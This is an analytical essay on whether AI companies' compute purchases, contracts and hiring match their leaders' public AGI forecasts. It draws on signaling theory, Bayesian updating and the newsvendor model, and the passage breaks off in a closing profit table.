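# Do AI companies' spending and behavior match their leaders' stated AGI timelines?

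## What AI leaders have said about when AGI will arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make the strongest publicly available AI models, are all working toward AGI or something much like it. Their leaders often say publicly when they expect to get there. Most of the dates they give are before 2030, and a few executives think AGI is already here.

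The same companies sign contracts that run far past those dates. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, within two to three years. A year earlier, Google had agreed to buy electricity for 25 years from Duane Arnold, a closed nuclear plant in Iowa whose owner plans to restart it in early 2029. Deliveries should therefore begin at about the time Hassabis expects AGI, and Google will be paying for the electricity into the 2050s.

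This isn't a contradiction, since a world with AGI might need all the electricity it can get. But it raises the question of whether AI companies spend, hire and borrow as if they believed their leaders' dates. That question is about whether the leaders are sincere, which is separate from whether their dates are accurate. A chief executive who names 2028 to please investors could still turn out to be right.

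### What the word covers

AI leaders' stated timelines (the dates or ranges by which they publicly say AGI, or something like it, will arrive) are hard to compare because the leaders are not all forecasting the same thing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the phrase "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he uses again in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). One machine as able as an ordinary office worker wouldn't meet that standard. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities and doesn't count good marks on narrow tests. Kanchwala describes the "Einstein Test" that Hassabis has proposed, which checks whether a system trained only on what people knew up to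 1911 can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has the least demanding definition of the four. His "Minimal AGI" is an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Most people can't derive general relativity, so a system could meet Legg's definition and fail Hassabis's test. A system could also meet OpenAI's definition by being very good at the work that customers pay for, while lacking abilities that Hassabis would insist on. OpenAI's definition is probably the most useful for judging a company's spending, because it is the one tied to revenue.

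Some executives think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. The evidence it presents includes Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, and 99.9% when the software around the model preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. These scores are impressive, but success at grid-based games doesn't show that Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns most of the economy.

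Huang had made a milder claim a few days earlier, according to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. He said on Nvidia's August earnings call that AGI had been achieved for many tasks, and added that the industry hadn't agreed on what intelligence is, let alone how to measure AGI. Huang pointed to a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score by an Nvidia system, which wrapped Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in software that gave it a lasting memory and a supervisor. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, replied that Nvidia had only cleared the public demonstration games. Huang also imagined a future Nvidia with about 40,000 human employees and 400,000 or even 4 million digital ones, so he seems to expect many people to keep their jobs after AGI arrives.

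### The dates

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has the least clear timeline. In an interview released on the day of Huang's earnings call, he gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI, 新智元 reported. By December he was talking about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as saying that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", but he gave no date for it.

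Legg is the only one who gives a probability. Digg reported in November 2026 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*) that he thought minimal AGI was more likely than not to arrive before 2028 and gave 65% as a provisional figure. The table lists these statements alongside those of other leaders whose companies are spending heavily on AI or selling the chips for it.

| Leader | Statement | Date implied | Change since 2024 | Source or occasion |
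|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026: AGI by the end of the year. December 2026: "eve of the singularity" | End of 2026, then none | Nearer: in January 2025 he expected AGI before January 2029 | 新智元; Sanders |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026: "powerful AI" likely if scaling continues a year or two longer | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Almost none | Amodei |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026: two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Nearer | Kanchwala |
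| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026: 65% for "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | Slightly nearer: in 2023 he gave even odds for 2028 | Digg |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026: AI smarter than any human this year or next | End of 2026 or 2027 | Later: in 2024 he expected it by the end of 2025 | World Economic Forum, Davos |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025: superintelligence is "in sight" | No date | None to compare | Open letter |
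| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | February 2025: companies that declare AGI are gaming benchmarks | No date | None to compare | Podcast interview |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | June 2025: AI will shrink the corporate workforce within a few years | No date for AGI | None to compare | Memo to staff |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026: "AGI has arrived" | Already here | Nearer: in 2024 he said AI might pass any human test within five years | AGI Society |

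The entries for Zuckerberg, Nadella and Jassy are more than a year old, and any of the three may think differently now.

A forecast of "two to three years" can be repeated for a decade, so it helps to convert each forecast into a calendar date. Kanchwala notes that in January 2025 Amodei said AI could outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years, which meant early 2027 to early 2028. In June 2026 he said "a year or two", which points to mid-2027 or mid-2028. That phrase is imprecise, but his date slipped by only about half a year in 17 months, if it slipped at all. Musk's date has moved back almost as fast as time has passed.

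Hassabis, by contrast, has moved his estimate earlier. At one point he expected AGI in five to ten years at the earliest, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he still broadly expected it around 2030 but had begun to think 2029 possible. By October his range was late 2028 to late 2029, about a year earlier than in May. Outlets cite different figures for his older estimates, and Kanchwala calls the exact path of his predictions disputed.

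Some of this movement may reflect mood as much as evidence. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published in July 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin says that many experts' timelines grew longer during 2025 and then shrank again within weeks. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Yet an index of AI ability that combines 40 benchmarks had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, including during the months when experts were more pessimistic. Karpathy had good reason to change his mind, because the new agents were much better. But someone following that index alone would have had little reason to lengthen a forecast in 2025 and then shorten it again.

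### Why the dates are weak evidence of belief

A forecast of AGI is easy to make and can greatly benefit the person who makes it. heise online describes the promise of AGI as the industry's "fig leaf" for burning through billions of dollars. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and 新智元 argues that Altman must have AGI to show by then, or he will face a rival that listed first, is worth twice as much and already makes a profit. This is a commentator's guess at a motive, but it is plausible, and Altman would have that motive whether or not he believed his date. Whether OpenAI had reached AGI also mattered commercially, because its contract with Microsoft once tied some of Microsoft's rights to it.

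The leaders who most need outside capital tend to give the earliest dates, but the table shows this pattern only roughly. Nadella and Jassy, whose companies have large profits from other businesses, give no date. But Hassabis and Legg both give dates, even though Google has large profits too. Huang also gives a date and doesn't need to raise money, though he does sell chips to companies trying to build AGI.

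Sounding worried can also benefit a company. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer and that companies must slow down. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype and of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules to suit itself. Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits had joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

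So a reputation for caution attracts staff, whom AI companies compete hard to hire. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes this dynamic but observes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practice whether or not it swayed them. Rivals may then get a false idea of how much it matters.

OpenAI's leaders now sound cautious too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart their systems may become, with safeguards required before each step up. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and industry critic, is skeptical of such statements. He told his followers that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he cited OpenAI's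 efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that in November a group found Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. This seems inconsistent with his caution, but less clearly inconsistent with his timeline, since his forecast would lead one to expect the company's work to speed up. His plan also relies on companies and governments slowing down together, because a company that slowed alone might fall behind.

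An executive who privately doubted the dates would have good reasons to say much the same things in public, so these statements should change an outsider's mind only a little. None of this shows that anyone is lying.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Accuracy is easier to check, at least for forecasts that have come due. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly.

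Some forecasts of AI progress were far too slow. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. An unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for one of these in September 2026, Axios reported. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

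Todd has a stake in the result because he argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But most of the numbers he scores are published, and he reports his own failures, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, but he notes that most correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

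A much smaller scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), seems to contradict him. It tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September. Only one of the five came true. The four misses include three predictions for 2025 by leaders of AI companies. Anthropic's Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, xAI's Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and OpenAI's Altman that AI agents would join the workforce.

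The two verdicts can be reconciled, because the ledger counts a forecast as missed once its deadline passes, even if it comes true a few months later. Wiblin reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic was saying Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. Amodei was wrong about 2025 and about code in general, but he was far closer than anyone who dismissed the idea. No comparable evidence supports Musk's forecast yet.

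Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as they said. Applying this to Hassabis's two to three years gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035, and applying it to Amodei's forecast for "powerful AI" gives mid-2027 to mid-2032. These ranges are rough, and the rule may not work for AGI, because it comes from short-range forecasts about things that people could measure, and the leaders don't agree on what would count as AGI. But even if AGI takes three times as long as Hassabis predicts, it will arrive with most of Google's nuclear contract still to run.

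## How an action can be evidence of a belief

Google would have good reason to buy 25 years of nuclear electricity if Hassabis's AGI dates are right, and almost as good a reason if AI turns out to be a useful but ordinary business that needs large data centers. So an outsider can't tell from the contract alone which future Google's managers expect. Other actions are better evidence, and economists have worked out a good deal about which ones and why.

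### Choices, words and costs

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists study what people choose instead of relying on "utility", or satisfaction, which nobody could measure. If someone buys apples when they could have afforded pears, the choice reveals a preference for apples. Economists call this approach revealed preference. Samuelson wanted to get rid of utility, but the research he started produced tools for inferring it from records of choices (Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). Most economists never accepted his more radical idea of defining preferences as choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The same approach can be extended to beliefs. A person's or company's revealed belief is the one that would best explain what they do, whatever they say.

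It is sometimes reasonable to take leaders at their word even when they would lose little if their statements proved false. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company deciding whether to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, she will describe her ability honestly and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it regardless, she will say she is able whether or not it's true, and the company learns nothing. AI leaders who need investors' money are closer to the second case.

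Many real situations fall between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a speaker who knows more than the listener and whose interests only partly match the listener's. It shows that the speaker can still convey some information, but only by indicating a broad range in which the truth lies. The more closely their interests match, the more informative the speaker can be.

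Suppose investors think AGI could be anywhere from zero to 20 years away, with every date equally likely, and a chief executive knows the true date. The executive wants investors to believe in a date two years too early, and investors know this. Exact dates would be useless, because executives would take off two years, investors would add two back, and executives would start taking off four. But investors can still learn something if executives say "soon" when AGI is less than 14 years away and "not soon" otherwise. Investors who hear "soon" will guess seven years, the middle of the range from zero to 14, and those who hear "not soon" will guess 17. An executive who knows the answer is 14 would like investors to believe 12, which is equally far from both guesses, so executives on either side of the 14-year cutoff have no reason to switch. If executives wanted to shift investors' beliefs by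 five years instead of two, the cutoff would move to 20 years, and investors would learn nothing because every executive would say "soon".

AI leaders' fondness for phrases like "a few years" fits this model, although honest uncertainty would produce the same phrases.

Lying is riskier in some corporate statements than in others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, information that listeners can verify, so that a speaker can leave things out but can't lie. A podcast interview is close to cheap talk. A prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, is much closer to the other end because false statements in it carry legal liability.

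An action can be convincing evidence of a belief if it would be expensive for someone who didn't hold that belief. Such an action is called a costly signal. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), where the signal is education and the hidden fact is a worker's ability. In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 unit of value and more able workers produce 2. Employers can't tell them apart, so they pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Education costs more able workers half as much as it costs less able ones. If the required amount costs a less able worker 1.5, that worker would keep only 0.5 after paying for it, and does better to skip it and earn 1. A more able worker pays 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so gets the education. Employers can then tell who is more able, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive.

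The requirement distinguishes the more able from the less able only if its cost to the less able is between 1 and 2. Everyone meets it if that cost is below 1, and nobody does if it is above 2. AI companies' actions can be uninformative for either reason. If a data center is so profitable that any cloud company would build it, building it doesn't show that a company believes in AGI. And if a contract is so dangerous that even a convinced believer would refuse it, refusing it isn't evidence of doubt.

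Spence also notes that people who get an education needn't think of themselves as signaling. Likewise, a company that signs a contract only because it needs the chips can still reveal what its managers expect. His model is about people who enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI leaders make public forecasts often enough to have such a reputation to lose, which makes their statements a little more credible. But the penalty for missed forecasts seems small, since investors still back Musk's companies even though his predicted dates have slipped.

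### Why one action fits many beliefs

Beck repeats a philosopher's example in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam loves wasabi will be wrong about what he eats next. The observer must know what Sam believes to infer what he wants, and vice versa. Manski (2004) argues more generally in *Measuring Expectations* that the same choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations.

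An AI company's decision to invest may reveal little about how likely its managers think AGI is. Suppose a company can build a data center that will make $90 billion if AGI arrives soon and lose $10 billion if it doesn't. If its managers think the probability of AGI soon is p, they expect to gain 90p − 10(1 − p) billion dollars, which is positive whenever p is above 10%. Managers who think the probability is 15% will build, and so will managers who are almost certain of AGI, so the decision shows only that they think the probability is above 10%.

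Constraints can hide a belief. A company whose managers expect AGI next year may build no more than a company run by doubters if it can't get enough chips, electricity or loans. Competition can also lead a company to build without expecting AGI. Suppose a company will lose $15 billion of its existing business to a competitor if it doesn't build the data center. An executive who is sure AGI is not coming will build anyway, since losing $10 billion on the data center is better than losing $15 billion of business.

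Manski's remedy is to ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. Legg's 65% is such a forecast. But this works best when the person has nothing to gain from the answer, and Legg works for a company that sells AI. It makes sense to consider statements and actions together, giving more weight to whichever would have been harder to fake.

### How much an action should change an opinion

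Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much weight to give. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. For a leader who says AGI is coming soon, the rule is:

odds of sincerity after seeing the action = odds before × (probability of the action if sincere ÷ probability of the action if not)

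The part in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. If a sincere leader and an insincere one are equally likely to take an action, the ratio is 1 and the action provides no evidence.

An observer might start out 50% confident that a leader sincerely expects AGI soon. The company then raises its capital expenditure, the money it spends on lasting assets such as data centers and chips. The chance of this might be 90% if the leader is sincere and 80% if not, since demand for AI is growing either way. The ratio of those chances is 1.125, so the observer's confidence rises only to 53%. A contract that would bankrupt the company if AGI came late would be stronger evidence. Perhaps 30% of sincere leaders would sign one, but only 5% of insincere ones. That ratio is 6, so the observer's confidence would rise from 50% to 86%.

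| Action | Probability if sincere | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if the company does it | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises capital spending | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| Signs a contract that would bankrupt it if AGI came late | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% | 42% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The result for the contract depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of insincere leaders would sign. If 15% would, perhaps because they expected a government rescue, confidence would rise only to 67%.

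In the example, signing the dangerous contract is strong evidence of sincerity, even though most sincere leaders would refuse it, because doubters are far less likely to sign it. The last column shows that a company's failure to act can also be evidence. Raising spending is so normal that a company that didn't raise it would give the observer more reason to change their mind than one that did. Refusing the dangerous contract should lower the observer's confidence only a little.

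The ratios for a series of actions can be multiplied only if each action is fresh evidence. In that case, five increases in spending, each with a ratio of 1.125, would take confidence from 50% to 64%. If the same growth in customer demand caused all five, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one increase.

### Four questions to ask

Estimating likelihood ratios for real decisions is mostly guesswork, but the data center example suggests four questions that help separate revealing actions from uninformative ones.

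1. What does the action cost if the belief is false? If the data center would lose $90 billion without AGI instead of $10 billion, managers would need to think AGI at least 50% likely before building it. The loss should be judged against the size of the company, since $10 billion could ruin a start-up but not Google.
2. Can the company undo it? If it could sell the data center and recover $8 billion of the $10 billion, building would make sense for anyone who put the chance of AGI above about 2%. This is why it matters if a contract is non-cancelable, meaning that the company must pay whether or not it uses what it bought.
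3. Whose money is at risk? If lenders would bear $8 billion of the loss, the company's owners again need only about a 2% chance of AGI to want the data center. Founders who invest most of their own wealth give much better evidence of their beliefs.
4. Would someone who expects useful but ordinary AI do the same? If the data center would make money without AGI, the decision to build it doesn't depend on AGI at all.

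The answer to the last question can override the others. Even an enormous, irreversible investment made with a company's own money may reveal nothing about its leaders' timelines if ordinary demand for AI was enough to justify it. For this reason, Google's nuclear contract is weak evidence.

### Whose belief it is

A company's actions don't reveal a single belief, because the people who influence them have different beliefs and incentives. The founders may expect AGI in two years and own shares that would rise sharply if it arrived. The finance chief has to explain any missed forecasts. Directors answer to shareholders, who may disagree with one another about AGI. Lenders have the least reason to risk money on AGI, because they receive the same interest whether the borrower builds it or merely stays solvent.

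A large project usually needs several of these people to agree, so the most doubtful person with a veto may limit its size. Modest spending is therefore weak evidence that a chief executive is insincere. Heavy spending can also be misleading, if a worried board pushed a skeptical executive to keep up with rivals. Actions are the best evidence of a leader's beliefs when the leader can act without anyone's permission. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, for instance, so Meta's spending is better evidence of his beliefs than Microsoft's is of Nadella's.

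Good evidence that a leader sincerely expects AGI soon may not be good evidence that AGI is near. People who think AGI is possible soon are more likely to found or join a company that aims to build it, so these companies would have many sincere believers even if AGI were far away. Suppose that 60% of leaders would sincerely expect AGI soon if it were near, and 40% would if it weren't. An observer who initially gives a 50% chance that a leader is sincere and a 50% chance that AGI is near then sees the leader's company sign the dangerous contract. The observer's confidence that the leader is sincere rises to 86%, as before, but their confidence that AGI is near rises only to 57%.

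### "If they believed it, they wouldn't do that"

Critics of AI companies often argue in the opposite direction, citing actions that seem to show doubt. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, collects examples such as "If the Superintelligence were near, OpenAI wouldn't be selling ads." (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.) Other examples cite Anthropic's openings for software developers, reports that it had hired lawyers to prepare a stock listing, and OpenAI employees selling their shares. The essay argues that all these arguments are mistaken, because a company whose leaders expected superintelligence soon would have good reasons to do the same things.

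One reason is the need to raise money from investors. The essayist estimates that the cost of training the best models rises tenfold every two years. A company that paid for this from its own revenue would lose to one that also spent investors' money. Most investors judge a company by its revenue, which lags well behind what its AI can do. They wouldn't believe a plan to have a superintelligence invent 100 new drugs, but they can put a value on a share of online shopping sales. Once a company has promised them advertising, it has to deliver it, or they will doubt its other promises.

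Companies that expect superintelligence soon also have reason to build ordinary products as insurance. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* points out that a few hundred engineers working on ads and health features cost these companies relatively little, and that this work matters most if AI progress stalls. Superintelligence might also earn less than people expect, because cheap copies could soon follow it. The essayist estimates that Chinese models are about six months behind the best, and expects to be using an older free model in 2028 instead of paying for the newest. The companies also distrust one another, and if each leader thinks that the first to build superintelligence will control it, almost any compromise that raises money will seem worth making.

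The point about insurance is the most convincing, because a leader who gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2029 should still prepare for the other 30%. Selling ads is some evidence of doubt, but it is very weak, and critics are wrong to treat it as proof. If 80% of sincere leaders and 95% of insincere ones would sell ads, an observer who was 50% confident that a leader was sincere should become 46% confident after seeing the company sell them.

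If a company's leaders talk about superintelligence in public but about shopping commissions in private meetings with investors, at least one audience isn't hearing what the leaders really expect. An observer needs a reason to think the investors are that audience.

The essayist complains that critics treat both hiring and cost-cutting as signs that AI doesn't work. That's fair, but defenders can make the same mistake. If believers and doubters would both run ads, hire, sell shares and list their companies on the stock market, then none of these actions supports the essayist's claim that the leaders "wholeheartedly" believe they are about to create superintelligence.

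The essayist attributes the critics' habit to years of failed promises. Musk has said for a decade that fully self-driving cars were imminent. In 2017 the investor Vinod Khosla predicted that radiologists would be obsolete within five years, but employment at American diagnostic imaging centers has since grown faster than employment overall. These failures are a reason to doubt the accuracy of technology leaders' forecasts, but a weaker reason to doubt their sincerity, since a sincere optimist can be wrong year after year.

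The argument "if they believed it, they wouldn't do X" works when a believer would lose a lot by doing X and could easily avoid it, while a doubter would want to do it. For example, a founder might say that AGI will soon multiply the company's value, yet sell almost all of their shares at today's price without needing the cash. If 5% of sincere founders and 30% of insincere ones would do this, the sale should lower an observer's confidence that the founder is sincere from 50% to 14%. The founder could still have an innocent explanation, such as a fear that AGI will make money worthless, but it would have to be convincing.

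The same reasoning applies to what companies fail to do. If 95% of sincere leaders and 50% of insincere ones would take some cheap precaution against AGI arriving on schedule, then skipping it should lower confidence that a leader is sincere from 50% to 9%. Neither lack of money nor pressure from rivals would be much of an excuse, because the precaution is cheap.

Insurance also stops being a good explanation when a company puts too much of its resources into it. A company that expects AGI within three years might sensibly put a tenth of its staff and chips into products that AGI would make pointless. But if it put most of them there, it would be hard to explain why its leaders didn't move more of them to building AGI.

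## How much computing power a believer in short timelines should buy

An AI company that believes AGI is close can act on that belief most directly by buying more compute, the processing power of chips in data centers. Companies need compute to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. In early 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one of the shortest timelines in the industry, yet Anthropic was spending less on compute than some of its rivals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

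The interview came out on February 13, 2026. In the weeks before, Amazon had announced plans for $200 billion of capital spending that year, and Alphabet for up to $185 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

### Why Anthropic didn't buy more

Amodei had just told Patel that he was at least 90% sure of getting a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and that he had a hunch, at about 50/50, that it would take only one to three. Patel couldn't reconcile this with the caution about compute that Amodei had been describing to investors and journalists. The market for an AI that can do everything a Nobel Prize winner can is worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expects one soon should want the biggest data center they can get. Caution seemed rational to Patel only for someone with "more moderate timelines".

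Amodei's answer was that there will be a diffusion lag, a delay between an AI being able to do valuable work and customers paying for it at scale. He was fairly sure when the geniuses would arrive, but thought the trillions in revenue might take another year, or two, or conceivably five. An AI might invent a cure for a disease in the lab, but someone still has to manufacture the drug and get it past regulators. Even the fast rollout of Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone. Software spreads more easily, but individual programmers and start-ups still adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months before large companies, which have lawyers and security departments to satisfy.

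Patel had already called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. An AI can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a company that has vetted one copy can take on a thousand more without the risk of a bad hire. Employers pay people around $50 trillion a year despite the trouble of recruiting them. If AI could replace those people, he argued, companies should adopt it faster than they hire new employees. He is probably right that the lag will shrink as AI improves, since an AI that can do a whole job can also do much of the work of setting itself up. But it can't make a regulator hurry or give a junior manager the authority to sign a contract. A lag of a year or two seems reasonable.

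The lag matters because Anthropic has to order compute before it knows how long the lag will be. Building or reserving a data center takes one to two years. When Amodei spoke, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and had reached about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A company that expected this could order $1 trillion a year of compute starting at the end of 2027. It would have to commit for several years, so Amodei put the total cost at $5 trillion. He said that if revenue came to only $800 billion, there was "no hedge on earth" that could save the company. It would also go bankrupt if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. So Anthropic had bought enough compute for hundreds of billions in revenue, and accepted that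 it might have to turn customers away.

The most quoted version of this argument, the $800 billion one, is the least convincing because it assumes that the company spends all the revenue it expects on compute, which leaves no room for error. If each dollar of compute supported $2 of revenue, a company expecting $1 trillion would order only $500 billion of compute, and revenue of $800 billion would leave it with $300 billion to spare. The other two versions are much more convincing. If the growth came a year late, the same company would owe $500 billion with revenue of $100 billion. With fivefold growth, its revenue would be $250 billion, half of what it owed. Few companies could borrow enough to survive either shortfall.

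### Patel's replies

Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute if it ran a real country of geniuses. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies. They could also do AI research inside the company that made them, where they would have no outside customer to persuade. This answers the diffusion argument well but not the argument about ruin, because research doesn't bring in the money to cover this year's bills.

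Amodei asked whether there was much more benefit in buying $1 trillion of compute a year than $300 billion. Patel replied, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." Amodei agreed there would be some gain but thought the competitor might go bankrupt before enjoying it. He added that Anthropic couldn't buy $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 because that much wouldn't exist.

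Patel then asked whether Anthropic shouldn't want $10 trillion of compute by 2029, even if the geniuses took the full three years. Amodei replied that the whole industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 (data centers' size is usually given as the electric power they draw). He said the amount was tripling every year, which would make it about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029, and that each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. He concluded that the industry would be spending multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029, as Patel had said a believer should expect. On his figures, 2029 is the more likely date, because the capacity built in 2028 would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year and the capacity built in 2029 would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion.

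Patel objected that this described the industry, not Anthropic. He said that if Anthropic also tripled its compute every year, it would have about 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028. Amodei wouldn't give the company's own figures but said that Patel's were "too small". Later evidence supports Amodei. In September, 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, added up Anthropic's deals and estimated that its capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. The chipmaker Broadcom alone expected Anthropic to need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028.

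Patel also asked why Anthropic, which had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028, would take profits in the year the geniuses might arrive instead of spending the money on more of them. Amodei said that profit in this business comes mostly from errors in forecasting demand. In his simplified example, a company buys $100 billion of compute a year and plans to use half for research and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The company makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, more of the compute goes to research and the profit disappears. If demand is higher, more of the compute goes to customers and profit rises.

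Amodei denied that Anthropic was forecasting a profit because it was systematically buying too little compute, and said only that demand was hard to predict. But by his own account, a company that fears overbuying more than underbuying will usually end up short of compute and therefore profitable, and he had just explained why Anthropic fears overbuying more.

Patel's last and most serious objection was that Amodei's position seemed compatible with the view that AI is ten years away from generating trillions of dollars of value. Patel found Amodei's conclusion sensible, but only because he himself thought the geniuses were a long way off. "That's just not my view," Amodei said, adding that he found it hard to see how there wouldn't be trillions in revenue before 2030. In the slowest case he thought plausible, the geniuses would arrive in 2028, when revenue was in the low hundreds of billions,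 and revenue would reach the trillions two years later.

From that, listeners learn what Amodei believes, but not whether Anthropic's purchases would be different if he believed something else, which was Patel's point.

### Ordering before demand is known

Operations researchers have a standard model for this kind of decision, the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to decide in the morning how many papers to buy, without knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and a customer who finds none left is a lost sale.

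Suppose the seller pays $1 for a paper and charges $3. If she buys one too few, she loses $2 of profit, which is the cost of being under (cu). If she buys one too many, she loses the $1 she paid for it, the cost of being over (co). She should buy another paper as long as the chance of selling it, multiplied by $2, is greater than the chance of being stuck with it, multiplied by $1. So she should keep buying until the probability that she has enough papers for everyone reaches

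cu ÷ (cu + co)

which here is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. If she charged only $2, cu would fall to $1 and she should stop at 50%. She would buy fewer papers, although her beliefs about demand were exactly the same.

Compute, like a daily newspaper, can't be saved to sell later, because the work a chip could have done while idle is lost. An AI company might think there is a 40% chance that customers will want to spend $1 trillion on its services, a 40% chance of $300 billion and a 20% chance of $100 billion. It can earn that revenue only if it has ordered enough compute.

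If a dollar of compute supports $2 of revenue, the company should order enough to have at least a 50% chance of meeting demand. An order sized for the $100 billion case has only a 20% chance, while one sized for the $300 billion case has a 60% chance, so the best order is $150 billion. If a dollar of compute supports $3 of revenue, the company needs at least a 67% chance. The $300 billion case falls short of that, so the company should order $333 billion of compute, enough for the top case. The table shows the profit from each order, in billions of dollars.

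| Revenue per dollar of compute | Order | Profit if demand is $1 trillion (40%) | Profit if demand is $300 billion (40%) | Profit if demand is $100 billion (20%) | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
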